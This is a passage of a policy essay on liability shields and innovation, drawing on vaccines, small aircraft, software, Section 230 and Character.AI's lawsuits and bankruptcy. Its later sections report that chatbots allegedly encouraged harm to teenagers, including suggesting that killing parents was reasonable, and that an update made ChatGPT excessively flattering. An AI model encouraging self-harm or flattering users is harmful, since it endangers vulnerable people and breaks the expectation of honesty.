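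Those attempts succeeded in the 1990s, when DTP was replaced by DTaP, a safer vaccine that contains purified parts of the pertussis bacterium instead of whole cells. Companies finished developing this safer product after the Act had removed most of their fear of lawsuits. The earlier lawsuits may have started some of this work, and Japan had used such a vaccine since 1981. Unlike an AI developer selling a companion app, the vaccine makers also had an unusually well-informed customer. The federal government bought at least half of all childhood vaccines, and its recommendations largely determined demand for the rest.

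In both versions of the study, Finkelstein found no increase in preclinical trials, which test vaccines in animals, or in patents. The companies seem mainly to have moved existing projects into clinical trials. In the first three years, almost all the extra trials came from companies that already sold vaccines. But companies report preclinical work less reliably than clinical trials and patent relatively few of their vaccine discoveries, so Finkelstein could have missed a modest rise in early research.

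Finkelstein judges that most of the investment the Act caused was probably wasteful, since companies were competing for sales where good vaccines already existed. That seems too harsh, because the extra trials were concentrated on whooping cough, where a better vaccine was needed.

The closest parallel in AI would be an AI medical adviser that a developer has built but shelved for fear of lawsuits. The vaccine evidence suggests that a shield could lead the developer to start testing it on patients within a year or two. Reaching the market could take much longer, although an AI product might need less testing than a vaccine. In Finkelstein's data, approvals of new vaccines rose only once a policy had been in place for at least seven years. The evidence gives little reason to expect a shield to prompt new basic research.

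### Lower prices and weak evidence on safety

Philipson and colleagues found that the price of DTP, excluding the tax, fell by 34% between 1988 and 1995. Measles and mumps vaccines, which had also carried high expected liability costs, became 31% and 22% cheaper. The prices of DT and the oral polio vaccine, which had attracted few lawsuits, stayed level or rose, so a general change in the vaccine market is unlikely to explain the declines.

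Whether a shield also makes products less safe depends on how strict the regulator is. Suppose the threat of lawsuits would lead a vaccine maker to reduce serious injuries to 5 per million doses. If the FDA allows no more than 2, the maker has to meet that stricter limit anyway, so removing liability lowers the price without causing more injuries. If the FDA allows 10, a shield could let injuries rise from 5 towards 10.

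Philipson and colleagues argue that the first case is typical of medicines. Companies rarely run more trials than the FDA requires, and plaintiffs rarely accuse them of breaking its rules. In their model, a liability shield then benefits society even if the FDA has chosen the wrong safety level, because liability would not have changed that level. They also assume that the FDA informs patients about the risks, so lower prices do not lead people to overuse a dangerous product.

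The study's direct evidence that safety stayed the same is weak, and much weaker than its evidence that prices fell. In a federal database of suspected side effects, it found an average of 15.4 reports per 100,000 children for five vaccines introduced before the programme and 9.3 for eight introduced later. The difference was not statistically significant, and individual vaccines varied so much that the data are also consistent with a moderate decline in safety. The reports are also an unreliable measure of safety, because anyone can file one without showing that the vaccine caused the problem. By this measure DTaP, at 8.4 reports, looks almost twice as dangerous as DTP, at 4.4, although DTaP was designed to be safer and is.

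The two studies also disagree about how generous the fund is. Finkelstein says its awards were set well below the average court award. Philipson and colleagues calculate that the average payment rose from about $420,000 in the early 1980s to about $1 million under the programme, although the mix of injuries may have changed.

### Did liability keep useful drugs off the market?

Drug makers have no comparable federal shield. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a drug's label does not block state-law claims that its warnings were inadequate, although federal preemption does protect makers of medical devices that went through strict review. Philipson and colleagues note that a company can be liable for leaving out a warning even if the FDA has forbidden it to add one. Michigan shielded makers of FDA-approved drugs from 1996 until early 2024, but protection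 in one state gives a company little reason to redesign a drug it sells nationwide.

The evidence on drugs is mostly about products that companies said they abandoned because liability was too expensive. The best-known example is Bendectin, a treatment for nausea in pregnancy that millions of women had taken. Parents sued its maker, Merrell Dow, claiming that the drug caused birth defects. The company withdrew it in 1983, citing the burden of litigation and insurance. Merrell Dow won most of the trials, including one in 1985 that covered hundreds of cases, and large studies did not find that Bendectin caused birth defects.

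The case that liability ended Bendectin is strong. The FDA had not asked for the withdrawal, a drug with the same ingredients stayed on sale in Canada, and the FDA approved that combination again in 2013. After the withdrawal, American hospitals admitted more women for severe vomiting in pregnancy, while the rate of birth defects did not fall. But bad publicity had also reduced sales, so the lawsuits may have led to the withdrawal partly by frightening patients and doctors. The drug also took thirty years to return, even though courts had begun to reject the scientific evidence against it long before then, possibly because the market was too small to attract another company.

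Liability plausibly deterred research into contraceptives, but this is harder to establish. Lawsuits over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections, drove A.H. Robins into bankruptcy in 1985. The next year, Searle stopped selling its Copper-7 device in the United States because of the cost of defending lawsuits, even though it had won most of its trials. A committee of the National Research Council and the Institute of Medicine concluded in 1990 that liability had contributed significantly to companies' reluctance to develop new contraceptives.

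But other pressures affected the same companies at the same time. The FDA required long and expensive safety tests, the pill already dominated the market, and some companies feared political controversy. Several had given up contraceptive research in the 1970s, before the worst of the litigation. Nobody has a good comparison group, such as a similar class of drugs that faced the same pressures without the lawsuits. The withdrawal of Copper-7 is good evidence that liability can push an existing product off the market, but the decline in research could have happened for other reasons.

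Liability can also penalize companies for dangers that the FDA missed. The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Merck withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and later set aside $4.85 billion to compensate patients. Philipson and colleagues accept that liability may make up for poor enforcement by the FDA, in which case a shield could reduce safety after all.

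### Small aircraft and the eighteen-year limit

American sales of small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. The manufacturers blamed liability. A maker could be sued over any plane it had ever sold, and people were still flying thousands of planes built in the 1930s and 1940s.

The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 bars most claims against the makers of aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft is 18 years old. A new part gets its own 18-year period. The Act does not apply if the maker hid safety information from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs. Bystanders, such as a person hit by a falling plane, can also still sue.

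In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2008), Helland and Tabarrok report that lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from a peak of 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. Cessna and Beech, which had left the market, began making small aircraft again soon after the Act, and Piper returned after bankruptcy. The Act probably helped, but the economy was also recovering, so the timing alone cannot show how much of the revival the Act caused.

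Helland and Tabarrok mainly studied accidents. The Act changed liability for planes whose makers had settled the designs at least 18 years earlier, so any immediate change in accidents had to come from the people using them. The economists followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, allowing for age, model and year of manufacture. Losing the right to sue the maker was associated with an 11% fall in the chance of an accident, from a base of about 0.74% a year. They estimate that this prevented about 150 accidents a year. Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, gives a figure of 13.6% for the version of the paper published in 2012.

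To check this result, the economists looked separately at planes that turned 18 after the Act had passed and again found a fall of 9% to 12%. When they repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the Act in 1987, the effect disappeared. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes gave a fall of about 15%, but this estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful because they bore more of the cost of an accident. They retired old planes sooner, and flying at night, when accidents are more often fatal, fell by about two-thirds from a low base. They were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The evidence on flying habits is weaker than the evidence on accidents, because the survey of flying hours covers only two years after the Act and the data on seat belts come from planes that crashed.

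The study was designed to hold manufacturers' safety efforts constant, so it does not show whether the Act made them less careful. A simple calculation suggests that the Act left them with most of their incentive to build safe new planes. Suppose a plane brings expected liability of $1,000 a year for 40 years. If the maker discounts future costs at 5% a year, these payments are worth about $17,200 when it designs the plane. The first 18 years account for about $11,700 of that, so the Act removes about a third of the incentive. For a plane that was 18 years old in 1994, the Act removes all the remaining liability, but that liability could no longer improve the design because the plane had already been built.

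AVweb's *GARA* reports that the time limit shifted much of the liability to other aviation businesses. It also describes a federal appeals court ruling that a flight manual is part of the aircraft, so revising the manual can start a new 18-year period. A maker that learns of a danger in an old plane therefore has a legal reason not to update its manual.

Other evidence that shields can reduce accidents is less direct. Viscusi cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that linked state laws limiting liability to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, excluding motor accidents, between 1981 and 2000. Because the study combines many kinds of law and accident, it cannot show whether products became safer, people took more care, or something else changed.

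### How these conditions compare with those for AI

Each of these industries received its shield under conditions that AI developers mostly do not face.

| Product | Check before sale | Compensation for injured people | Claims that remain against the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccines | FDA approval | No-fault fund paid for by a tax on doses | Badly made batches and some inadequate warnings |
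| Covid-19 vaccines | FDA approval or emergency authorisation | Taxpayer-funded programme with limited benefits | Wilful misconduct |
| Small aircraft | FAA certification | No fund, but victims can sue others, such as the pilot | Most claims for 18 years, and bystanders' claims after that |
| General-purpose AI models | No federal approval required | Ordinary lawsuits | No general shield, so all the usual claims |

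The check before sale matters most, because Philipson and colleagues' argument for a shield depends on it. The FDA reviews some AI software that diagnoses disease, so a shield for that software might do little harm if the FDA's standards are strict enough. It does not review most general chatbots, although people ask them about their symptoms. Liability may be a large part of the reason chatbot makers have to be careful, so removing it would be riskier. Conditional immunity, a shield that a company earns by meeting requirements, would not solve this if the only requirement were to publish a safety plan. A company can publish a plan without making its product as safe as a regulator would demand.

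A compensation fund would help victims who could not afford a long lawsuit, but the vaccine fund would be hard to copy for AI. A special master can check whether a child had convulsions within a few days of a recorded dose. Deciding whether months of conversation with a chatbot caused a suicide is much harder, and no table of typical injuries exists. If a tax on developers paid for the fund, a flat charge per user would cost a careful developer as much as a careless one. A charge based on risk, like the original vaccine tax, would reward developers of safer models, but somebody would have to estimate how much harm each model causes.

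An 18-year limit would do little to protect AI developers, since they usually replace their models within a few years. A much shorter limit would be harder to justify for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can change or withdraw it at any time, while Cessna could not redesign a plane it had sold in 1960. If each update restarted the period, as a revised flight manual can, developers would also have a reason to delay safety fixes.

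The aircraft study is most relevant to AI products whose users can prevent accidents themselves. Pilots are trained and licensed, and they can decide not to fly at night. A software company using a coding agent can test the code before relying on it, and might do so more carefully if it could not sue the developer. A teenager using a companion app is far less able to judge the danger or guard against it, so shielding the app's maker is unlikely to produce the same gain in safety.

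## Software and internet services, which grew up with little liability

Congress passed statutes specifically to protect vaccine and aircraft makers, but software makers are protected mostly by ordinary contract and tort rules, which happen to favour products that rarely cause physical injury. Software has also been one of America's most inventive industries, so people who want to limit AI developers' liability often cite it as a model.

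### Why software makers seldom pay

Before using a program, a customer normally accepts a licence that says the seller is not responsible for defects. According to The New Republic's *Bad Code*, American courts have consistently let sellers disclaim almost all liability this way, although they stopped decades ago accepting similar disclaimers from makers of physical goods.

A contract can greatly reduce what a software seller owes when its product fails. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled more than eight million Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and says it lost over $500 million. But Delta's contract with CrowdStrike capped the damages it could claim, and CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the company to owe single-digit millions of dollars at most, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's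 $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. The contract does not bind people who never agreed to it, such as Delta's passengers.

Those passengers would face the economic loss rule, which generally stops people from using tort law to recover purely financial losses. It also prevents a customer from escaping a contract's limits by calling a broken promise a tort. Delta argued that the rule should not apply, but the judge replied that two sophisticated companies could have agreed to avoid it. The rule does not cover physical injury, so if the same update had shut down a hospital monitor and a patient had died, the family could have sued for negligence.

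The rule also doesn't block every claim between businesses. In May 2025 the judge let Delta argue that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent and trespassed on its computers by installing an update after Delta opted out of automatic updates. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) describes this as permission to pursue much of the lawsuit, while Transportation Today treats it as a victory for CrowdStrike. Both descriptions are defensible because the surviving claims could be worth half a billion dollars or very little, depending on whether the cap applies to them.

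Doubts about whether software is a product protect its makers from strict product liability, but not from negligence claims. Snapchat once had a filter that displayed how fast a user was moving. After young people died in a high-speed crash, their parents sued Snap, the app's maker, for designing the filter negligently. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the case proceed without deciding whether Snap was liable. Negligence claims against software makers are difficult too, because lawyers have struggled to say what counts as reasonable care in writing code.

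### Section 230 and text that a model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act further protects internet companies. Congress passed it in 1996, after two New York rulings had given online services a reason to leave harmful posts alone. *Don't Shoot the Message Board* (Masnick, 2019) recounts that in 1991 a court excused the online service CompuServe because it had no chance to review the material. In 1995 another court held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable for a user's post about an investment bank, because Prodigy had tried to enforce rules of civility.

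Section 230 removed the penalty for moderating. The law does not treat a website as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provides, whether or not the site moderates. The protection has exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and sex trafficking.

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Facebook even though its algorithms had suggested content from Hamas to users. Another appeals court reached the opposite result in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), treating the app's recommendation of a "blackout challenge" video to a child as TikTok's own speech. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, discusses both cases and concludes that a platform is safer when it hosts users' material than when it generates something new from it.

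Section 230 is therefore unlikely to cover text that a model writes itself. If a chatbot invents a story that a named teacher stole money, the developer can't blame anyone else for providing it. AI companies could argue that a chatbot only remixes what other people wrote in its training data, but Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* says this defense should fail whenever the false statement did not exist before the chatbot produced it. The developer would have a better argument if the chatbot had copied the accusation word for word from somebody's blog.

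The few rulings on generative AI fit this distinction. A federal court in California decided that X kept its protection when it used AI to moderate posts. In two cases against Meta, the same court said that Meta might lose the protection by using AI to improve advertisements, depending on how much it had contributed.

Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch has suggested that Section 230 would not protect chatbots, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. An expert told Fortune (2025) that the protection "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content, and pointed out that Character.AI had not even claimed it in court. Lawler (2025) reports in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT* that OpenAI, by contrast, has argued that Section 230 blocks the claims in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit over a teenager's suicide.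 The question remains open, but a developer that planned a product around this protection would be taking a large risk.

### Dean Ball's argument that innovation follows limited liability

The policy writer Dean Ball links software's success to its legal position in *How Should AI Liability Work*, a February 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional. He writes that innovative American technologies very often have limited liability, and lists Covid vaccines, SpaceX's rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media. He adds that ride-hailing companies designed their businesses partly to minimise liability. His most important example is software, which he credits with driving American growth for at least two decades. He warns that tort liability could bring that growth to "a dramatic halt".

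Ball chose his examples from technologies that succeeded, so they cannot show that limited liability helped. If six in ten American industries had limited liability, about six in ten successful industries would have it even if it made no difference. A fair test would also count industries that failed despite limited liability and those that succeeded without it. Congress capped the nuclear industry's liability in 1957, yet American utilities began building almost no reactors between the late 1970s and the 2010s. Personal computers, mobile phones and lithium-ion batteries spread quickly even though their makers faced ordinary product liability.

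An industry's success may also lead to its liability protection, rather than the other way around. Governments are more likely to shield a technology from lawsuits if they already want it, as the American government did with Covid vaccines, and a growing industry can pay for lobbyists. This objection does not apply to SpaceX, which was founded in 2002, because Congress set up the liability rules for commercial launches in 1988. But since the rules came so much earlier, they can't explain why American launches increased when they did.

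Advantages other than low liability could account for much of software's growth. A company can copy a program for almost nothing, sell it worldwide and run it on computers that become cheaper every year. Programs such as spreadsheets also rarely cause injuries, so their makers would have paid little in damages even under strict liability.

Ball's argument is strongest for websites that publish other people's posts. Suppose a forum earns a tenth of a cent from each post, and one post in a million leads to a lawsuit that costs $50,000 to defend. The expected legal cost is 5 cents a post, fifty times what the forum earns from it. Even if the forum won every case, it would have to close or publish far fewer posts.

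This is why supporters of Section 230 care so much about early dismissal. Masnick and Beadon (2026) argue in *section 230* that most of the law's value comes from getting weak cases dismissed at once, because the threat of long litigation would otherwise lead websites to delete lawful material. That fear is reasonable, given how much DuPont spent to win lawsuits over jaw implants.

### Attempts to measure the effect on investment

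Few economists have tried to measure how Section 230 affected investment. The main attempt is Masnick's 2019 study, which the trade group NetChoice co-published. It compares the United States with Europe, where websites lose their protection if they know about illegal material and leave it up. The table gives the study's counts of social media, e-commerce and cloud computing companies founded from 2000 to 2014, and percentages calculated from those counts.

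| | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 27,538 | 12,381 |
| Raised over $10 million | 2,680 (9.7%) | 466 (3.8%) |
| Raised over $100 million | 410 (1.5%) | 47 (0.4%) |

Masnick concludes that American companies were five times as likely to raise over $10 million and nearly ten times as likely to raise over $100 million. Those figures compare the number of companies without adjusting for America having more than twice as many to begin with. An individual American company was about 2.6 times as likely to raise over $10 million and 3.9 times as likely to raise over $100 million.

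Even the corrected gap includes the effects of every other difference between the two regions. Masnick tries to allow for this in a separate estimate. Investment in American internet platforms from 2005 to 2007 was four to six times as high as in Europe, and he halves that ratio because American venture capital was about twice as large overall. He attributes the remaining two- or threefold difference to the law. But America's larger single market and its cluster of experienced investors in California could have favoured internet companies in particular, and halving the ratio does not remove those effects.

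Music streaming offers a cleverer comparison, because American copyright rules for websites resemble Europe's general rules for them. If liability matters, Europe should do relatively well in music. European streaming companies did raise more money between 2000 and 2014, about $900 million against just over $300 million in America. But this is weak evidence about the law, because two companies, Spotify and Deezer, received the most European money.

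Masnick also looked at countries that changed their rules. In India, start-up investments more than doubled in the three years after a 2015 ruling that strengthened websites' protection. But he counted investments in start-ups of all kinds during a boom, and had no comparison group. Investment in Russia fell as the government tightened its internet laws, but sanctions and a collapse in the oil price came in the same period. He found no clear rise in investment after Argentina's courts strengthened protection in 2014, which he attributes to the country's small start-up industry.

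Two more estimates come from groups with a similar interest in the answer. Copia Institute's *The Unintended Consequences of Internet Regulation* (2023) reports that investment declined after Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018 to allow claims over sex trafficking. Project DisCo, a technology trade group's blog, cites a forecast that weaker protection would cost the American economy $440 billion over a decade. The forecasters derived that figure from a survey of consumer preferences, not from observed changes in investment.

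The most careful study, *Lost in the Clouds* by the economists Josh Lerner and Greg Rafert, concerns copyright. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that Cablevision, a cable company, could store customers' recorded programmes on its own servers, which reduced the risk that film studios would sue cloud computing companies. Courts in France and Germany ruled the other way. Lerner and Rafert compared venture investment between America and Europe, between European countries and between American court circuits, and found that the decisions had significant effects on investment. An earlier version of Lerner's work, commissioned by the technology trade association CCIA, put the American gain at $728 million to $1.3 billion, according to Techdirt's *Study Shows How SOPA/PIPA Will Harm Investment In Key Innovations*.

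Lerner and Rafert's comparisons are fairly convincing evidence that a liability ruling can affect venture capital investment. But the Cablevision ruling both lowered expected liability and ended a period of legal uncertainty, so investors may have been responding partly to the certainty. The losses fell on film studios, which could negotiate new contracts, so the study did not need to weigh the extra investment against deaths or injuries.

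Liability could also affect which companies enter a market. The law professor Eugene Volokh worries on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, that if AI companies become liable for libel by their software, insurers may refuse to cover them. The richest companies could pay damages themselves, but start-ups might not be able to. None of these studies measures how often liability keeps companies out of a market.

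### What weak liability did to software security

The harm from software makers' freedom from liability fell mostly on their customers. In *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software*, Biczók, Romanosky and Liu argue that commercial software is less secure and safe than other consumer goods mainly because of incentives, since consumers bear most of the harm from bad software. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes the same argument in *Information Security and Externalities*: a company that does not pay for security failures has every reason to keep adding features. *Bad Code* describes a "fix-it-later" culture of releasing products early and repairing them afterwards.

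The CrowdStrike contract shows how strong this incentive could be. If the cap turned out to be $5 million, CrowdStrike would bear 1% of the loss Delta alleges. Liability alone would then give CrowdStrike reason to spend a dollar on precautions only if it saved customers in Delta's position more than $100. Delta says CrowdStrike failed to take the simple precaution of releasing the update in stages, so that a fault would show up on a few machines first. CrowdStrike should also suffer for such mistakes through damage to its reputation, but Delta was still using the same CrowdStrike software when the judge ruled.

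The American government reached a similar diagnosis in its 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy, which said that too many sellers ignore best practices and proposed shifting liability to careless ones (Woods, 2024, *Software Liability and Insurance*). Specialists commonly think sellers underinvest in security, but their evidence is indirect, because nobody has compared ordinary software with similar software whose makers paid for all the harm it caused. Customers may also have accepted some insecurity in exchange for getting more features sooner. That excuse is weaker when buyers can't judge how secure a program is, and it fails when a hacked computer is used to attack other people.

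Specialists disagree much more about whether liability would have solved the problem, partly because customers also have to take precautions. American and United had nearly recovered from the CrowdStrike outage within three days, while Delta took five. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed the delay on Delta's ageing systems and its refusal of help. An airline that expected full compensation would have less reason to modernise its systems.

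The problem is worse when one careless user endangers others, for example by failing to install a security update. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* models this kind of shared risk and advises against making sellers pay for users' losses. *Attack-Prevention and Damage-Control Investments in Cybersecurity* (Lam, 2016) finds that a seller liable for all damage would spend too little on preventing attacks and too much on limiting the damage afterwards. Lam proposes combining a minimum security standard with liability for part of the harm. Both results are theoretical, like those from the models of AI developers and their customers, and depend on assumptions about how users behave.

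Another objection, published in Lawfare, is that sellers should bear more of the cost but tort law may not be the best way to make them do so. The article proposes stricter security rules for software that the government buys and more disclosure about how sellers develop their products. The federal government is a large enough customer to demand both, and its requirements take effect without a decade of lawsuits. Woods thinks insurers, who see evidence from many incidents, could help if the law let them sue the seller after paying a customer's claim.

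### How the exemption is ending

The EU has begun to end the exemption by statute. Its new product liability directive covers software, but not purely financial losses like Delta's. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for digital products, and its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm in question, which can include the act's requirements.

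The US Congress never turned the 2023 strategy's proposal into a general law on software liability, but courts have increasingly let people sue over how internet services are designed. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 does not block the state's claims that Instagram's features addict young people (Law360, *Massachusetts High Court Rejects Section 230 Defense In Instagram Addiction Suit*, 2026). A month earlier, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million to a young woman who blamed social media addiction for her depression.

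On 10 August a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not make a company immune from being sued, as Axios' *Meta, others lose appeal to drop thousands of social media addiction lawsuits* (2026) reports. A company that fails to get a case dismissed early must therefore usually go through the whole case before it can appeal on Section 230 grounds. More than 3,000 lawsuits can now continue. Meta has asked the Supreme Court to review a similar Nevada case, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026).

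The White House's 2026 AI framework calls for a national standard that would displace state AI laws, and recommends that states not hold developers liable when other people use their models unlawfully. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability* discusses the proposal. It would give developers protection similar to Section 230's when criminals misuse their models, but would not obviously protect them when a chatbot gives an ordinary user dangerous advice.

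### How far software's history applies to AI

Nobody can say how software would have developed under full liability, because no comparable industry has had it. Europe's websites had weaker protection from liability than America's, but its software sellers also used licences that restricted their liability. The nearest comparison is software inside cars, aircraft and medical devices, whose makers pay for injuries. But regulators also control those products, so any difference in safety or speed of development could be due to regulation rather than liability.

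Software's record therefore suggests that an industry can grow very fast with little liability while neglecting harms to other people. It does not show that the industry needed so little liability to grow. Ball does not claim that AI should inherit the whole exemption. He would keep it for traditional software but is unsure how long it should last for AI, which may soon make more important decisions and injure people who never agreed to any terms.

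Ball suggests that AI systems could negotiate contracts that set out who pays for what, with stricter terms for a hospital than for a florist. In return for taking part, AI companies would be shielded from tort claims. The main weakness, which a reader points out in a comment under the essay, is that an injured bystander has no contract with the developer. The contracts could include compensation for bystanders, but the two companies negotiating them would have little reason to be generous unless the law required it.

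AI developers also start with less protection from liability than earlier internet companies had, and the amount depends on the product. If a coding agent deletes a bank's records, the bank has signed a contract and lost only money, so the old rules protect the developer almost as well as they protected CrowdStrike. If a companion chatbot encourages a teenager to kill himself, the economic loss rule doesn't apply, and Section 230 probably doesn't either. Existing law therefore gives developers another reason to prefer business customers, in addition to those Ramakrishnan gives.

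## Which AI products companies have launched, restricted or withdrawn

If liability drives developers away from risky products, it should affect companion chatbots first, since existing law gives their makers little protection. Companies rarely admit to dropping a product for fear of lawsuits, so outsiders have to infer the reason from what changed, when, and what other pressures the company faced.

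Before anyone had sued, Google declined to release to the public a conversational chatbot that Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas had built there. The two left in 2021 to found Character.AI, and Shazeer later said that large companies faced too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun. A start-up with few assets thus took on a product that a rich company had refused, as the theory of judgment-proof companies would predict, although Shazeer's explanation was about reputation rather than damages.

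### Character.AI and its teenage users

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024. On the same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*, the company introduced changes meant to stop its chatbots from having sexual conversations with minors. Its engineers had probably started that work earlier, so the filing is unlikely to have prompted it. The company could have been responding to the death of Garcia's son eight months before, or to the expectation of a lawsuit.

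Two Texas families then sued the company over harm to children aged 11 and 17. They alleged that a chatbot had suggested that killing one's parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time. In May 2025 the court let most of Garcia's claims proceed. In mid-September three more families sued, two in Colorado and one in New York, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*.

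On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes a temporary limit of two hours a day, a new age-checking system, and plans to let teenagers make videos and stories with the characters instead. Earlier changes had raised the company's care level, but this one reduced its activity level by ending these chats for a whole class of users.

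The timing suggests that lawsuits played a part, and the law firm Morrison Foerster drew that conclusion at the time. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025), which represents several of the families, had long wanted the company to raise its age limit. But Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, told TIME that the timing was unrelated to the lawsuits. He cited new research on the risks of chatbots, including their tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

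Anand's denial is weak evidence. His company was still defending the suits, so he had good reason not to say that lawsuits had forced it to fix the old product. The research he cited also concerned a problem that affects adults, and the company let adults keep chatting.

Regulation is a stronger rival explanation. Character.AI cited questions from regulators, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies in September. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots on 13 October. Two weeks later, the day before Character.AI's announcement, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* reports that Kathleen Farley of Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association,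 compared Character.AI's ban to the film and video-game industries' voluntary age ratings, but the games industry set up its ratings after senators threatened to regulate it.

The lawsuits and the political pressure were connected. Garcia's complaint made her son's conversations public, and she testified to a Senate subcommittee six weeks before the ban. Even if regulators directly prompted the ban, they might have acted later, or not at all, without the lawsuits. A statistical study that counted only damages and legal fees would miss this effect.

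The company may also have lost little by dropping teenagers. State attorneys general later said that minors held 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts, although some teenagers had presumably lied about their age. Anand said he was willing to lose some users, and that open-ended chats for teenagers might return once the technology improved. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Nolan that the ban left in place the design features that make users of any age emotionally dependent.

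### Character.AI's bankruptcy and sale

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle five cases in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. Dawn reports that the companies did not disclose the terms. The day after the settlements, Kentucky sued Character.AI in what Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the first chatbot-harm case by a state.

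The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The accounts suggest that lawsuits did not destroy the company.

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from a court declaration by Colin Adams, who had succeeded Anand as chief executive. In 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. From January to August 2026 it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff. If it had matched its best month's revenue throughout those eight months, it would have taken in $42.4 million and still lost at least $33 million, or more than $4 million a month, before legal fees.

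By August, Character.AI was actually losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Legal costs could account for some of the difference, but so could other expenses and a drop in revenue from its peak. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said its legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy but that the business was unsustainable even without them. Larger competitors also lose money on AI, but they can raise new capital or use advertising revenue to pay for it. Liability may therefore have hurt Character.AI most by making investors reluctant to rescue it, though this can't be confirmed from the published figures.

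The sale shows how an app can outlast the company that owes damages for it. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI is seeking to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. People with unpaid claims would have to collect from the proceeds rather than from the app's new owner.

A company backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors won the auction for the app, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Its opening offer was $10 million, and *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the winning bid at over $32 million. Disney will pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the technology. A court hearing on both deals is due on 7 and 8 December.

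The two bids total about $52 million, while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million. A company valued by investors at $1 billion in 2023 could therefore have paid only a small fraction of that valuation in damages. The families who settled were better placed than later claimants may be, because Google was a party to the settlement.

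Investors were still willing to buy a companion app with this history. They will be liable for any new injuries, but the product they bid for differs from the one Garcia sued over because no minor's account will transfer to them. Forty-two attorneys general had tried to block the sale over the privacy of children's conversations, so that condition may be due more to regulators than to fear of damages.

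### Companion chatbots at other companies

Other companies' choices help to test whether liability was decisive. Meta's main problem was an August 2025 Reuters report that its internal rules allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. In October, Meta announced that parents would be able to block its AI characters, though it faced no well-known lawsuit over a death linked to them. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters. Meta also faced the FTC inquiry and other lawsuits over children's safety, so liability may have contributed, but bad publicity and political pressure seem enough to explain the changes.

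Elon Musk's company xAI, by contrast, released a flirtatious animated companion called Ani in July 2025, two months after the court let Garcia's case proceed. All American developers faced roughly the same law, so the ruling alone cannot explain why one company restricted companions while another launched them. xAI may have expected to keep children away from Ani, or it may have cared less about the risk.

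State laws are now adding to the pressure on these products, but *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are seeking exemptions for some of their most important ones.

### OpenAI after the Raine suit

OpenAI started to change how ChatGPT treated distressed users before the first family sued it over a suicide. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. On 4 August it announced that ChatGPT would remind users to take breaks during long sessions.

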